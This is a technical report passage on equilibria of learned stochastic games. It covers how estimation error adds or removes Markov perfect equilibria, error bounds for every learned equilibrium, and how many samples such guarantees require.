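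The tied equilibrium (R,R) fails this test. The left-hand side of player 1's equation there is 0.63xy, and both its derivatives are zero when x and y are zero. Player 2's equation has the same form, so the matrix is all zeros and the test does not guarantee that an equilibrium will remain nearby. An equilibrium is regular if every player has only one best action in every state, as at (L,L).

Even when a game has finitely many equilibria, a small change in rewards can remove one. The game with the tied (R,R) has only two, well separated from each other, and one of them can vanish. Doraszelski and Escobar point out that the notion of regularity Haller and Lagunoff used in their earlier proof of finiteness places no condition on unused actions. An equilibrium can therefore satisfy it and still disappear after a tiny change in rewards.

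For any given transition probabilities, almost all rewards produce a game in which every equilibrium is regular. With enough samples, each equilibrium of such a game has exactly one learned equilibrium near it. Upper hemicontinuity rules out learned equilibria anywhere else, so the learned game has the same number of equilibria as the true game.

Maskin and Tirole reached a similar conclusion by a different method in 2001. They call an MPE robust if every game with slightly different payoffs has an MPE close to it. They proved that almost all games with a fixed finite number of periods and a given division of histories into states have finitely many MPEs, all of them robust. Their proof works one period at a time, starting from known results for games played once.

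They wanted this result because a slight change in payoffs can make almost any detail of the past relevant to the players' preferences. The Markov restriction, taken literally, would then exclude almost nothing. But if a nearby equilibrium exists, those details have only a small influence on behaviour in it, so the restriction still serves its purpose.

### How small the error has to be

Neither theorem gives the size of error below which an equilibrium is sure to survive. Suppose q is 0.8 for (L,L), 0.10 for the mismatched pairs and 0.10 + m for (R,R), where m is a small positive number. (R,R) is regular for every such m, because each player strictly prefers R when the other picks R. But an error slightly larger than m/2 in each of two estimates can reverse that preference, so (R,R) withstands less error as m approaches zero.

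"Almost all" excludes only the exact tie, m = 0. Many of the remaining games may still be close to a tie, and no single error size is small enough for all of them. If m is 0.001, the players need more than 700,000 calls for each pair before the true difference between (R,R) and a mismatched pair is twice the standard error of the estimated difference. With 100 calls, (R,R) is about as likely to vanish as if the tie were exact.

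The players also cannot use the theorems to find out whether their own game is close to a tie, because that depends on the probabilities they are trying to estimate. A particular game can still have an exact tie. The two-route game has one at (R,R), which depends on all four pairs of choices having the same immediate reward. A bonus of any size for picking R would make (R,R) a strict equilibrium.

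Doraszelski and Escobar use a continuity argument to show that learned and true equilibria lie close together, but they do not quantify how close the two games must be for this to hold. Subramanian and colleagues, who draw a similar comparison with their own work, obtain explicit error bounds, but only for how closely a learned equilibrium satisfies the equilibrium conditions in the true game.

### Why every selection rule jumps

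Even if every true equilibrium persists, the players need a way to choose among them. Doraszelski and Escobar note that little is known about which equilibrium people will play after a game changes. They suggest the one reached by following the old equilibrium continuously as the old game changes into the new one. This choice is well defined for small changes around a regular equilibrium, but no selection rule can keep its choice continuous over larger changes.

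To see why, suppose the probability q is t for (L,L), 1 − t for (R,R) and 0.3 for mismatched choices, and that t rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Only the transition probabilities change, as they do between two sets of estimates.

(L,L) is an equilibrium when t is at least 0.3, since a player who leaves it gets a success probability of 0.3 instead of t. For the same reason, (R,R) is an equilibrium when 1 − t is at least 0.3, or in other words when t is at most 0.7. The mismatched pairs are never equilibria. Between 0.3 and 0.7 there is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Each is indifferent when the other picks L with probability y, where

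yt + 0.3(1 − y) = 0.3y + (1 − t)(1 − y),

which gives y = (0.7 − t)/0.4. At t = 0.3 this probability is 1 and the randomised equilibrium coincides with (L,L). At t = 0.7 it is 0 and the randomised equilibrium coincides with (R,R).

Every selection rule must jump somewhere as t increases from 0.2 to just above 0.7. At t = 0.2, (R,R) is the only equilibrium, so the rule must choose it. While t is below 0.7, the other equilibria are a positive distance from (R,R), so a rule that does not jump must stay there. Just above 0.7, (L,L) is the only equilibrium, so a rule that has stayed at (R,R) must then jump, changing the probability of L from 0 to 1.

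The randomised equilibrium connects the other two, but in the wrong direction. As t rises from 0.3 to 0.7, its probability of L falls from 1 to 0. A rule can use it as an intermediate step, for example by jumping from (R,R) to the randomised equilibrium and later to (L,L). The first jump is smaller than one half only when t is above 0.5, and the second only when t is below 0.5. Since t is rising, the first jump happens at a lower t than the second, so at least one of them must be one half or more.

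These jumps are consistent with the persistence of regular equilibria. Each of the three equilibria is regular and changes smoothly throughout the interior of its range. The matrix of derivatives becomes singular only at t = 0.3 and t = 0.7, where ties appear. Players who follow (R,R) upwards from t = 0.2 keep it until t = 0.7, while players who follow (L,L) downwards from t = 0.8 keep it until t = 0.3. At t = 0.5, the two procedures therefore select different equilibria of the same game.

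Choosing the equilibrium with the highest payoff only determines where the jump occurs. This rule selects (R,R) when t is below 0.5 and (L,L) when t is above it. Both pairs are worth 0.45 at t = 0.5, so the payoff changes continuously, but both players switch routes. Estimates of t of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite routes, and more accurate estimates do not remove the jump if the true value is exactly 0.5.

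The proof applies to exact equilibria. A rule that may return 0.025-approximate equilibria can be continuous here. For instance, both players could raise their probability of L steadily from 0 to 1 as t goes from 0.49 to 0.51. The rule's choices would still change from one route to the other when the estimates change by 0.02.

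## What is guaranteed for every equilibrium of a learned game

Estimation error can add false equilibria to a game and remove true ones. An equilibrium of the learned game may still be an α-approximate MPE of the true game for some small α, which is often good enough. Who can rely on such a guarantee depends on which strategy profiles it covers:

| The guarantee covers | Who can rely on it |
|---|---|
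| At least one equilibrium of the learned game | Someone who can tell which one it is |
| The equilibrium that the solver returns | A single planner who knows how the solver chooses |
| Every equilibrium of the learned game | A single planner who does not know how the solver chooses |
| Every combination of parts from different equilibria | Players who each run their own solver |

Suppose q is 0.8 for (L,L), 0.28 for (R,R) and 0.3 for mismatched choices, and sampling error has made (R,R) a false equilibrium of the learned game. (L,L) is an exact equilibrium of both the learned game and the true game, so a guarantee for at least one equilibrium holds with α = 0. That guarantee doesn't help a planner whose solver returns (R,R), where each player could gain 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 by switching.

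A guarantee for every equilibrium of a learned game may not cover combinations of strategies from different equilibria. In the original two-route game, where q is 0.8 for either match, estimates of 0.83 for (L,L) and 0.77 for (R,R) produce a learned game with three equilibria. In the true game, no player can gain by leaving (L,L) or (R,R), and a player can gain at most about 0.013 by leaving the randomised equilibrium. Every learned equilibrium is therefore a 0.013-approximate MPE of the true game. But if one player takes L from (L,L) and the other takes R from (R,R), both get 0, and either could gain 0.72 by switching.

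### A bound for every learned equilibrium

Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan proved a guarantee for every equilibrium of the learned game in terms of two errors. The reward error ε is the largest difference between the true and learned one-period rewards. The transition error δ is the largest total variation distance between the true and learned next-state distributions, over all states and joint actions.

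The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the true probabilities of three next states are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 and the learned ones are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the distance is 0.05. This is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The theorem states that every MPE of the learned game is an α-approximate MPE of the true game, with

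α ≤ 2(ε + γδ · span(r)/(1−γ)),

where span(r) is the difference between a player's highest and lowest one-period rewards in the learned game. Subramanian and colleagues first published the result for exact equilibria, in a 2021 conference paper. Their longer version, which appeared in a journal in 2023, also covers solvers that return approximate equilibria. If the solver's profile is an α₀-approximate MPE of the learned game, α₀ is added to the bound.

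The theorem holds for errors of any size and does not require the equilibrium to be regular. It therefore applies to games with ties, which the persistence results of Doraszelski and Escobar do not cover.

### The proof, one player at a time

For any MPE π̂ of the learned game and any player i, fixing the other players' strategies at π̂₋ᵢ leaves player i with a one-player problem. This problem has a learned version, with the learned rewards and probabilities, and a true version, with the true ones. Since π̂ is an equilibrium of the learned game, π̂ᵢ is optimal in the learned version. The proof shows that π̂ᵢ is nearly optimal in the true version.

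The bounds ε and δ on the differences between the two games also hold for the two one-player problems. Both problems average their game's rewards and transition probabilities over the other players' possible actions, using the same weights from π̂₋ᵢ, and an average of errors cannot exceed the largest error.

Now compare the payoffs of π̂ᵢ in the two versions. Let V(s) be its true payoff from state s, let V̂(s) be its learned payoff, and let e be the largest difference between them in any state. The difference has three sources:

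- The first period's rewards may differ by ε, which contributes at most (1−γ)ε.
- The payoffs from the next state onwards may differ by e, which contributes at most γe.
- The probabilities of the next state may differ by δ. Moving an amount δ of probability between states changes the average of V̂ by at most δ times the gap between its highest and lowest values, so this contributes at most γδ · span(V̂).

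Together these give e ≤ (1−γ)ε + γe + γδ · span(V̂). Moving γe to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives

e ≤ ε + γδ · span(V̂)/(1−γ).

The same bound applies to the difference between the best payoffs available to player i in the two versions. Each best payoff is the largest entry in a list with one entry per action, and if two lists differ by at most d in every entry, their largest entries also differ by at most d. The rest of the calculation is unchanged, because V̂ is also the best payoff in the learned version.

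The best true payoff is therefore at most V̂ + ε + γδ · span(V̂)/(1−γ), and the true payoff of π̂ᵢ is at least V̂ minus the same amount. Subtracting one from the other shows that player i can gain at most

2(ε + γδ · span(V̂)/(1−γ)).

V̂ is a weighted average of one-period rewards, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them, and span(V̂) is at most span(r). Replacing span(V̂) with span(r) gives the theorem. The same steps apply to every other player.

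The proof uses only the fact that π̂ is an equilibrium of the learned game, so the bound holds for every equilibrium of that game, regardless of how the solver found it or why it chose it. But the proof does require the other players to follow π̂₋ᵢ.

### How loose the bound is

Subramanian and colleagues tested the bound on a game with two players, three states, two actions per player and γ = 0.9. They built an approximate version by hand, with rewards that differ from the true ones by at most 0.01 and transition probabilities that differ by 0.05 in total variation. They then computed an MPE of the approximate game, in which both players randomise in one state and play deterministically in the other two. In the true game, player 1 could gain 0.0053 by deviating from this profile and player 2 could gain 0.0028.

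The reported bounds are about 0.034 for player 1 and 0.030 for player 2, roughly six and eleven times the actual gains. These figures use span(V̂), which is 0.016 for player 1 and 0.011 for player 2. The game moves between its states so freely that the starting state hardly affects a player's long-run payoff. An error about the next state therefore has little effect on that payoff, and more than half of each bound comes from the reward error.

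With span(r) instead, the bounds would be about 0.83 and 0.73. Rewards in the game lie between 0.1 and 1, and the equilibrium already gives the players about 0.63 and 0.72, so neither could gain that much. The span(r) bounds can be computed before solving the game, but they are uninformative here. A planner who has solved the learned game knows V̂ and should use span(V̂).

That does not help in the two-route game. One of its states is worth 1 and another is worth 0, so both spans equal 1, and with known rewards the bound is 18δ. The payoff is 0.9q, so an error of δ in q changes it by 0.9δ, and no deviation gain at a learned equilibrium can exceed 1.8δ. The theorem's bound is ten times larger because it allows for an error in every period, while the two-route game has only one uncertain transition.

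Errors that recur can bring the payoff error close to its limit. Suppose a state pays 1 per period and continues with probability 0.999, and otherwise the game moves permanently to a state that pays 0. About nine times in ten, 100 simulator calls all return the paying state, which is then permanent in the learned game. The learned payoff is 1 and the true payoff is 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.999), about 0.991. The difference of 0.0089 is almost as large as the limit on e, which is 0.9 × 0.001/0.1 = 0.009.

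Total variation can also be the wrong measure of error. If the next price in a market will certainly be 1.00 and the model predicts 1.01, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, because the two distributions have no outcome in common. The Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far probability has to move, is only 0.01. Subramanian and colleagues use this distance to prove a second bound for games in which similar states have similar rewards and transition probabilities. In their three-state example, the second bound gives 0.048 and 0.040, slightly worse than the first, but the states there are only numbered, so the distance between them has no particular meaning.

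Guarantees for every equilibrium of an approximate game are much older than their use with learned games. In *Representation and Approximation of Noncooperative Sequential Games*, Whitt (1980) proved that any approximate equilibrium of the approximate game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, and gave an explicit relationship between the two tolerances. Whitt's model is also more general because it allows the approximate game to have different states and actions, which matters when a modeller merges thousands of similar states into a few. A learned game usually keeps the original states and actions and changes only the rewards and transition probabilities. In that case, the bound of Subramanian and colleagues is easier to apply.

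### True equilibria inside the learned game

The theorem describes how an equilibrium of the learned game performs in the true game. A planner may also want to know whether the learned game is missing any equilibria of the true game. Researchers who study simulation-based games have answered both questions together. In these games, nobody can write down the payoffs, but a simulator returns noisy samples of them. Examples include competing trading programs, advertising auctions and energy markets.

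Areyan Viqueria and colleagues consider games in which every learned payoff is within some η of the true one. They prove that every true equilibrium is a 2η-approximate equilibrium of the learned game, and that every 2η-approximate equilibrium of the learned game is a 4η-approximate equilibrium of the true game. They call the first property perfect recall, because the 2η-approximate equilibria of the learned game include every true equilibrium. Some of them may be false, but by the second property no player can gain more than 4η in the true game by deviating from one.

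Both properties follow from the definition of the deviation gain, which is the best payoff a player could get minus the player's current payoff. If every payoff changes by at most η, each term changes by at most η, so the deviation gain changes by at most 2η. A true equilibrium has a deviation gain of zero in the true game and therefore at most 2η in the learned game. A profile with a gain of at most 2η in the learned game has a gain of at most 4η in the true game. Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald (2022), in *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, state the general rule that, for any κ ≥ 0, a κ-approximate equilibrium of either game is a (κ + 2η)-approximate equilibrium of the other.

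These papers study games played once, but the same argument works for stochastic games. The comparison of V and V̂ in the previous proof did not use the fact that π̂ was an equilibrium, so it applies to every profile of Markov strategies. No payoff changes by more than

η = ε + γδ · span(r)/(1−γ).

With κ = 0, the rule of Mishra and colleagues then gives α ≤ 2η, which is the theorem of Subramanian and colleagues again.

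In the repeated prisoners' dilemma where cooperation is only barely an equilibrium, cooperation is no longer an exact equilibrium of the learned game if 88 of 100 simulator calls return "on". In that learned game, a player gets 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.88) = 0.481 by cooperating and 0.5 by defecting. Defecting gains less than 0.02, so cooperation is still a 0.02-approximate MPE, and a planner who searches the approximate equilibria will find it.

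This kind of search is harder because exact equilibria are usually separate points that a program can list, at least in principle, while approximate equilibria fill whole regions of the strategy space. It also returns more false equilibria, with deviation gains of up to 4η instead of 2η. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues consider it worthwhile because some properties of a game depend on all its equilibria. One is the price of anarchy, which compares the best total payoff the players could achieve with the total at their worst equilibrium.

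A guarantee for every exact equilibrium of a learned game does not always extend to approximate ones. To save simulator calls, some methods stop sampling a profile once it is clear that some player would do better to leave it. Suppose the payoffs at such a profile are known to within 0.1 and the estimated gain from deviating is 0.21. The true gain is then between 0.01 and 0.41, so the profile cannot be an exact equilibrium and the method stops sampling it. But a solver that accepts 0.21-approximate equilibria might still return this profile, even though a player could gain as much as 0.41 by deviating. More accurate estimates elsewhere in the game would not remove this risk.

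Mishra and colleagues found a gap of this kind in an earlier algorithm by Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and Greenwald. They gave a counterexample and showed that its guarantee held only for exact equilibria without randomisation, not for approximate ones as its designers had claimed. This matters in practice because such an exact equilibrium may be too hard to compute or may not exist. Mishra and colleagues' corrected rules for when to stop sampling restore the guarantee, and one also covers randomised equilibria. In some experiments the new algorithms needed up to half as many simulator calls as the best previous method for equilibria of similar quality.

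### A learned equilibrium can be worth far less than any true one

A small deviation gain does not imply a good payoff. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that in two-player zero-sum games, a learned equilibrium played in the true game must be worth about as much as some true equilibrium. They write that they do not know whether this holds in general.

A version of the two-route game shows that the answer can be no. The example is new here and does not come from their paper. Suppose the true and learned values of q are as follows:

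| Choices | True q | Learned q |
|---|---|---|
| (L,L) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (L,R) or (R,L) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| (R,R) | 0.10 | 0.11 |

In the true game, L is strictly better than R whatever the other player does. It gives 0.80 instead of 0.11 if the other picks L, and 0.11 instead of 0.10 if the other picks R. The only equilibrium is therefore (L,L), worth 0.72 to each player.

In the learned game, a player whose partner picks R does better with R, so (R,R) is also an equilibrium. In the true game, (R,R) gives each player 0.09. Either could gain only 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 by switching to L, so (R,R) is a 0.009-approximate MPE of the true game, as good an approximation as the theorem leads us to expect. Yet its value is one eighth that of the true game's only equilibrium. With 100 simulator calls for each pair of choices, (R,R) is an equilibrium of the learned game slightly more than a quarter of the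 time.

The deviation gain is small because it measures how much one player can gain by switching while the other does not. If player 1 switches to L, the payoff rises by 0.009, from 0.09 to 0.099. If player 2 then switches too, it rises by another 0.621, to 0.72. The definition of an approximate equilibrium uses only the first gain.

Shrinking the gap between 0.11 and 0.10 shows that no general bound exists. Let q be 0.10 + g for mismatched choices, where g is any positive number below 0.7, and leave the other two values unchanged. (L,L) is still the only true equilibrium, worth 0.72. But errors of g/2 are enough to make all three low values equal in the learned game, which makes (R,R) an equilibrium there. As g approaches zero, so do the size of the error and the deviation gain, while the difference in payoff stays at 0.63.

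Any bound on the difference in payoff that depends only on ε, δ, the discount factor, the range of rewards and the number of players, states and actions must be at least 0.63 for every positive δ. The difference is larger if q is 1 for (L,L), g for mismatched choices and 0 for (R,R). The true equilibrium is then worth 0.9 and the false one is worth 0. With a discount factor close to 1, the difference is almost the whole range of possible payoffs.

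The payoff can also be higher than at any true equilibrium. In the repeated prisoners' dilemma, suppose the true probability of staying "on" is 0.88 and the estimate is 0.89. The only true equilibrium is to defect in every period, which is worth 0. In the learned game, cooperation is an equilibrium, and players who carry it out get 0.481 each, as long as neither defects to gain an extra 0.019.

For any fixed game, the problem disappears as samples accumulate. The learned equilibria converge to true ones, and payoffs vary continuously with strategies, so the payoffs converge too. If the gap is 0.01, for example, (R,R) cannot be an equilibrium of the learned game once every estimate of q is off by less than 0.005. But no rate of convergence applies to all games. The necessary accuracy is half the gap, and the players do not know the gap.

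A guarantee with α below 0.009 would also exclude (R,R), but a planner would have to know to aim for 0.009. To get this guarantee from the theorem, the planner would need 18δ < 0.009, or δ < 0.0005, which is ten times the accuracy the example requires.

### Why zero-sum games are different

In a two-player zero-sum game, a small deviation gain ensures a payoff close to that of a true equilibrium. Let v be the value of the game to player 1, and let π be an α-approximate MPE. Player 1 has a strategy that guarantees at least v against any opponent. If player 1's payoff under π were below v − α, switching to that strategy would gain more than α, which is impossible in an α-approximate MPE. Player 2 likewise has a strategy that holds player 1 to at most v, so player 1's payoff under π cannot exceed v + α. Every true equilibrium gives player 1 exactly v, so the payoff under π is within α of the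 payoff in any of them.

The argument requires that each player can secure a full share of the payoff alone. In the shared-interest game, player 1 cannot guarantee 0.72, because the most player 1 can get against a partner who picks R is 0.099. A test that changes only one player's strategy therefore cannot detect the gap between 0.09 and 0.72.

The same numbers give a different result if player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins. In the true game, player 1 picks L, player 2 picks R to keep player 1's payoff down, and the value is 0.099. In the learned game, both players randomise, and each picks R about 98.6% of the time. Although player 1's learned strategy is almost the opposite of the correct one, player 1 still gets about 0.090 when both players use their learned strategies in the true game, which is less than 0.009 below the value.

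Zero-sum games also have a guarantee when the players follow different equilibria. Let v be the value of the game, and let π and μ be α-approximate MPEs. Player 1's payoff under π is at least v − α, and player 2 can lower it by at most α by deviating, so player 1's part of π guarantees at least v − 2α. Similarly, player 2's part of μ holds player 1 to at most v + 2α. If player 1 follows π and player 2 follows μ, the payoff lies between these limits, and neither player can gain more than 4α by deviating. The two profiles may come from different learned games, provided that each is an α-approximate MPE of the true game.

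### Searching for a good approximate equilibrium

A single planner who cares about payoffs can avoid bad learned equilibria by choosing, from all the 2η-approximate equilibria of the learned game, the one with the highest total payoff in that game. By the inclusions above, the best true equilibrium is among the candidates. If its total payoff in the true game is W, then with n players its total payoff in the learned game is at least W − nη, so the chosen profile's is too. The chosen profile therefore has a total payoff of at least W − 2nη in the true game, where it is also a 4η-approximate MPE. In the example with the 0.01 gap, this procedure finds (L,L).

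Searching only the exact equilibria of the learned game can miss the best true equilibrium, as it can miss cooperation in the prisoners' dilemma. The guarantee covers the total payoff, not each player's share, so a profile can satisfy it and still leave one player worse off than at the best true equilibrium. The total may also be higher than at any true equilibrium, as it is when the cooperating players each get 0.481.

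He and Parker (2026), in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, treat a small deviation gain and a high total payoff as separate requirements, and their algorithm for two-player games is designed to meet both with high probability. It keeps a set of transition probabilities consistent with the data and looks for profiles that are approximate equilibria under all of them. Among these, it chooses the one with the highest worst-case total payoff. It starts this search only when its bound on the effect of estimation error is at most a quarter of the required accuracy. The simpler procedure above needs the same margin, since 2nη equals 4η for two players.

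He and Parker's games have undiscounted goals, such as reaching a target state, so Fink's theorem does not apply and an exact equilibrium in Markov strategies may not exist. If one does exist, the algorithm returns an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is close to that of the best exact one. If none exists, the algorithm may either report this or return an approximate equilibrium. He and Parker assume a central learner that controls both players, so one computation determines both players' strategies.

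## How many samples a guarantee for every equilibrium needs

The robustness theorem takes the transition error δ as given. A planner has to decide how many simulator calls will make δ small enough, but no number is certain to, because the samples can always be unlucky. Sample bounds therefore allow a small failure probability p. If n is the number of calls for each state and joint action, the bounds specify how large n must be for the guarantee to hold with probability at least 1−p.

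### Two published bounds

Subramanian and colleagues give two bounds. For known rewards and a solver that returns exact equilibria, the first is

n ≥ 2γ² · span(r)² · ln(2|S||A|N/p) / ((1−γ)⁴α²),

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of joint actions and N the number of players. The second is

n ≥ cγ · r_max² · ln(8|S||A|N/((1−γ)²p)) / ((1−γ)α²),

where r_max is the largest reward in absolute value and c is a constant. It applies when α is below r_max·√(1−γ). Leaving out logarithms, the bounds are of order (1−γ)⁻⁴α⁻² and (1−γ)⁻¹α⁻² in normalised payoffs. Halving α quadruples both. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the first by more than 10,000 and the second by a little more than ten. The number of states appears only inside the logarithm, so it hardly matters in either.

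The first bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n samples can be from its expected value using only the samples' range. The second comes from Bernstein's inequality, which also uses their variance. This helps because a player's total payoff has a limited range, so it cannot be highly uncertain in every period. But Subramanian and colleagues show that c is at least 64, so the first bound is smaller whenever γ is at most 0.5824.

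They work out both bounds for their three-state example, with γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and 99% confidence. The first bound requires 11,122,695 samples for each combination of state and joint action. The second requires 833,348 if c is 64, its lowest possible value. The example has twelve such combinations, so the totals are about 133 million and 10 million samples.

Subramanian and colleagues then simulated the procedure 1,000 times with 833,348 samples per combination. In each run they computed an equilibrium of the learned game and measured the deviation gains in the true game. Most gains were below 0.0001, a thousandth of the target. They remark that both bounds hold for every MPE of the learned game, but the simulation cannot confirm this because each run tests only one equilibrium.

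### When the equilibrium depends on the samples

Suppose a planner assigns a payoff to each possible next state and estimates the average payoff from samples. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error if the payoffs were fixed before sampling. If the payoffs depend on the samples, they may be high in exactly those states that were sampled too often, and the error can then be much larger than the bound.

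In a one-player problem, the analysis can avoid this by using the optimal payoffs of the true problem, which don't depend on the samples. This multiplies the error by 1/(1−γ), which is why the first bound contains (1−γ)⁻⁴ rather than (1−γ)⁻². In a game, however, player i's true one-player problem depends on the other players' strategies π̂₋ᵢ, which the solver computed from the samples, so the problem's optimal payoffs also depend on the samples.

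The journal version of the proof applies two sample bounds for a fixed one-player problem to the problem that π̂₋ᵢ creates, then adds up the players' failure probabilities. It gives no separate argument for why these bounds should still hold when the problem depends on the data.

The following example, which is new here, shows that the step can fail. Player 1 first chooses to stop, which is worth 0.6 to each player, or to continue to one of ten billion equally likely junctions. At each junction, both players pick L or R. They reach the state with a positive reward if their choices match and the state with zero reward if they differ. With γ = 0.9, a junction is worth 0.9 if they match and 0.45 if they randomise evenly.

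For α = 0.1 and 99% confidence, the first bound requires about 49 million samples per combination. At least 99% of the junctions will never appear in them, so the learned game gives those junctions probability zero. Now consider this profile:

- At every junction that appeared in the samples, both players pick L.
- At every other junction, both players randomise evenly.
- Player 1 continues.

This is an exact MPE of the learned game, because the players play an equilibrium at each junction and continuing appears to be worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, more than the 0.6 from stopping. In the true game, the players almost always reach a junction where they randomise, so continuing is worth only about 0.41. Player 1 could therefore gain about 0.19 by stopping, almost twice the permitted 0.1, however the samples turn out.

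So neither published bound can hold for every MPE in games of every size. The second requires even fewer samples here, about 2 million if c is 64, and with a larger c the example would just need more junctions. An ordinary solver could return this equilibrium. If it starts by randomising evenly everywhere and improves only the choices that affect the payoff from the starting state, it will keep randomising evenly at the unseen junctions. A solver that always picks L at every junction would avoid the problem, because its choice there does not depend on the samples.

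### A bound for all equilibria at once

One way to cover every equilibrium is to bound the error in the learned transition probabilities before considering any equilibrium. The robustness theorem then applies to all of them. The calculation below is also new to this report, although both of its parts are standard.

The total variation distance between the learned and true next-state distributions is the largest amount by which the learned distribution overstates the probability of any set of states. For one fixed set, Hoeffding's inequality says that the overstatement exceeds δ with probability at most exp(−2nδ²). There are 2^|S| sets of states, and |S||A| combinations of state and joint action. The probability that any of these errors exceeds δ is therefore at most

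2^|S| · |S||A| · exp(−2nδ²).

This is at most p if

n ≥ ln(2^|S| · |S||A|/p) / (2δ²).

In the three-state example, span(r) is 0.9, so the robustness theorem gives α ≤ 2 × 0.9 × 0.9δ/0.1 = 16.2δ. For α = 0.1, δ must be at most 0.1/16.2, or about 0.0062. The required number of samples is then ln(2³ × 12/0.01)/(2δ²), which is about 120,300.

Both published figures are larger than this, so in the three-state game they are enough for every equilibrium after all. The comparison changes as the number of states grows. The table keeps everything else in the example the same and gives the samples needed for each state and joint action, in millions:

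| States | First published bound | Second published bound, c = 64 | Bound for all equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.1 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 15.7 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 18.7 | 1.17 | 9.26 |
| 10,000 | 21.8 | 1.30 | 91.2 |

The new bound grows in proportion to the number of states because the logarithm of 2^|S| is |S| times the logarithm of 2. Each extra state adds about 9,100 samples per combination. The number of combinations grows too, so the total number of calls grows with the square of the number of states. With these parameters, the first published bound is larger than the new one for games with up to about 2,100 states, so it is enough for every equilibrium in those games.

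Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. With 100 equally likely next states and 1,000 samples, the estimated probability of a set of 50 states chosen in advance is typically off by about 0.016, but the probability of the set of states that came up too often is overstated by about 0.12. An equilibrium that depends on the data can have its high payoffs in exactly those states. In the junction game, keeping player 1's gain below 0.1 at every learned equilibrium requires the samples to reach at least 23% of the junctions, so n must grow in proportion to the number of junctions. The constant in the new bound may be far too large, but no bound that covers every equilibrium can depend only logarithmically on the number of states.

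Using the span of an equilibrium's learned payoffs instead of span(r) tightens this guarantee too. In the approximation that Subramanian and colleagues built by hand, the span is about 0.016. With that span and 833,348 samples, the guarantee would be about 0.0007 instead of 0.1, much closer to the gains below 0.0001 in most of their simulated runs.

The planner can also draw a second batch of samples to check the equilibrium that the solver returned. That equilibrium is fixed before the new samples arrive, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. With 1,000 states and the other parameters unchanged, about 197,000 new samples per combination are enough to estimate its deviation gains to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, compared with 9.26 million for the guarantee that covers every equilibrium. But the check may show that the equilibrium is a poor one, and it doesn't test any others.

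### Zero-sum games and smooth solvers

The same dependence on the data is also a problem in two-player zero-sum games, even though all their equilibria have the same value. Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020) address it explicitly in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*. They first show that on the order of (1−γ)⁻³ε⁻² samples per state and joint action are enough to estimate the equilibrium action values to within ε, whichever solver the planner uses. This bound is for payoffs that are not multiplied by (1−γ).

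For an arbitrary solver, Zhang and colleagues treat the action values of its profile as a payoff table in each state and solve that table to get strategies. These strategies can be worse than the accuracy of the values suggests, because an error in the values recurs every period, which can multiply it by 1/(1−γ). Offsetting this requires values that are more accurate by the same factor, which raises the number of samples to order (1−γ)⁻⁵ε⁻².

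The sample bound returns to (1−γ)⁻³ε⁻² if the solver is restricted to be smooth, meaning that its strategies change only slightly when the estimates do. Specifically, there must be a constant C such that if the equilibrium action values of two learned games differ by at most d, the solver's strategies for those games differ by at most Cd in total variation in every state. The bound contains C only inside a logarithm, so even a large C adds relatively few samples.

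An exact solver is usually not smooth. If L is worth 0.001 more than R, it always picks L, and if L is worth 0.001 less, it never does. One remedy is to add a small entropy bonus, which rewards randomising. With a weight of 0.01, the player picks L with probability 0.525 in the first case and 0.475 in the second. The result is only an approximate equilibrium, and the loss enters the bound as solver error.

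To compare these results with those of Subramanian and colleagues, replace ε with α/(1−γ), which removes two powers of 1/(1−γ):

| Result | Games | Without the factor (1−γ) | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanian and colleagues, first bound | General-sum | (1−γ)⁻⁶ε⁻² | (1−γ)⁻⁴α⁻² |
| Subramanian and colleagues, second bound | General-sum | (1−γ)⁻³ε⁻² | (1−γ)⁻¹α⁻² |
| Bound for all equilibria, derived above | General-sum | \|S\|(1−γ)⁻⁴ε⁻² | \|S\|(1−γ)⁻²α⁻² |
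| Zhang and colleagues, any solver | Zero-sum | (1−γ)⁻⁵ε⁻² | (1−γ)⁻³α⁻² |
| Zhang and colleagues, smooth solver | Zero-sum | (1−γ)⁻³ε⁻² | (1−γ)⁻¹α⁻² |

The second bound of Subramanian and colleagues holds for every equilibrium of a general-sum game. Zhang and colleagues proved a bound of the same order for zero-sum games, but only for a smooth solver, and wrote that it was not clear whether a general solver could achieve this order.

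### The auxiliary game

Zhang and colleagues separate the equilibrium from the samples by adapting a method that Agarwal and colleagues developed for one-player problems. For a state s, they make a copy of the learned game in which play never leaves s and s is worth a fixed payoff u. The samples drawn at s don't affect this copy, so its equilibrium payoffs are independent of them. They can then treat those payoffs as fixed when they use Bernstein's inequality to bound the sampling error at s.

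If u equals the equilibrium payoff of s in the original learned game, the copy and the original have the same equilibrium payoffs in every state. The right u depends on the samples, so Zhang and colleagues prepare a copy for each value in a grid of 2/(1−γ)² possible values, which is 200 when γ is 0.9. In a zero-sum game, changing u changes the equilibrium payoffs by at most the same amount, so one of the copies must be close to the original. The inequality has to hold for 200 copies instead of 2^|S| sets of states, and the logarithm of 200 is only about 5.3.

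This guarantees the equilibrium payoffs, but a guarantee for the strategies also requires the solver to return similar strategies for the copy and the original. Smoothness and a finer grid together ensure this. Zhang and colleagues warn that the independence argument fails for a strategy computed from the original learned game, such as its equilibrium strategy, and call this "one of the key subtleties".

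The method does not extend to every equilibrium of a general-sum game. Any equilibrium of the learned game still gives an equilibrium of the copy if u is set to each player's own payoff at s. But the copy may have many equilibria, and the samples at s may determine which one corresponds to the original. In the junction game, making the start permanent leaves 3 to the power of ten billion equilibria at the junctions, and which of them is harmful depends on the samples at the start.

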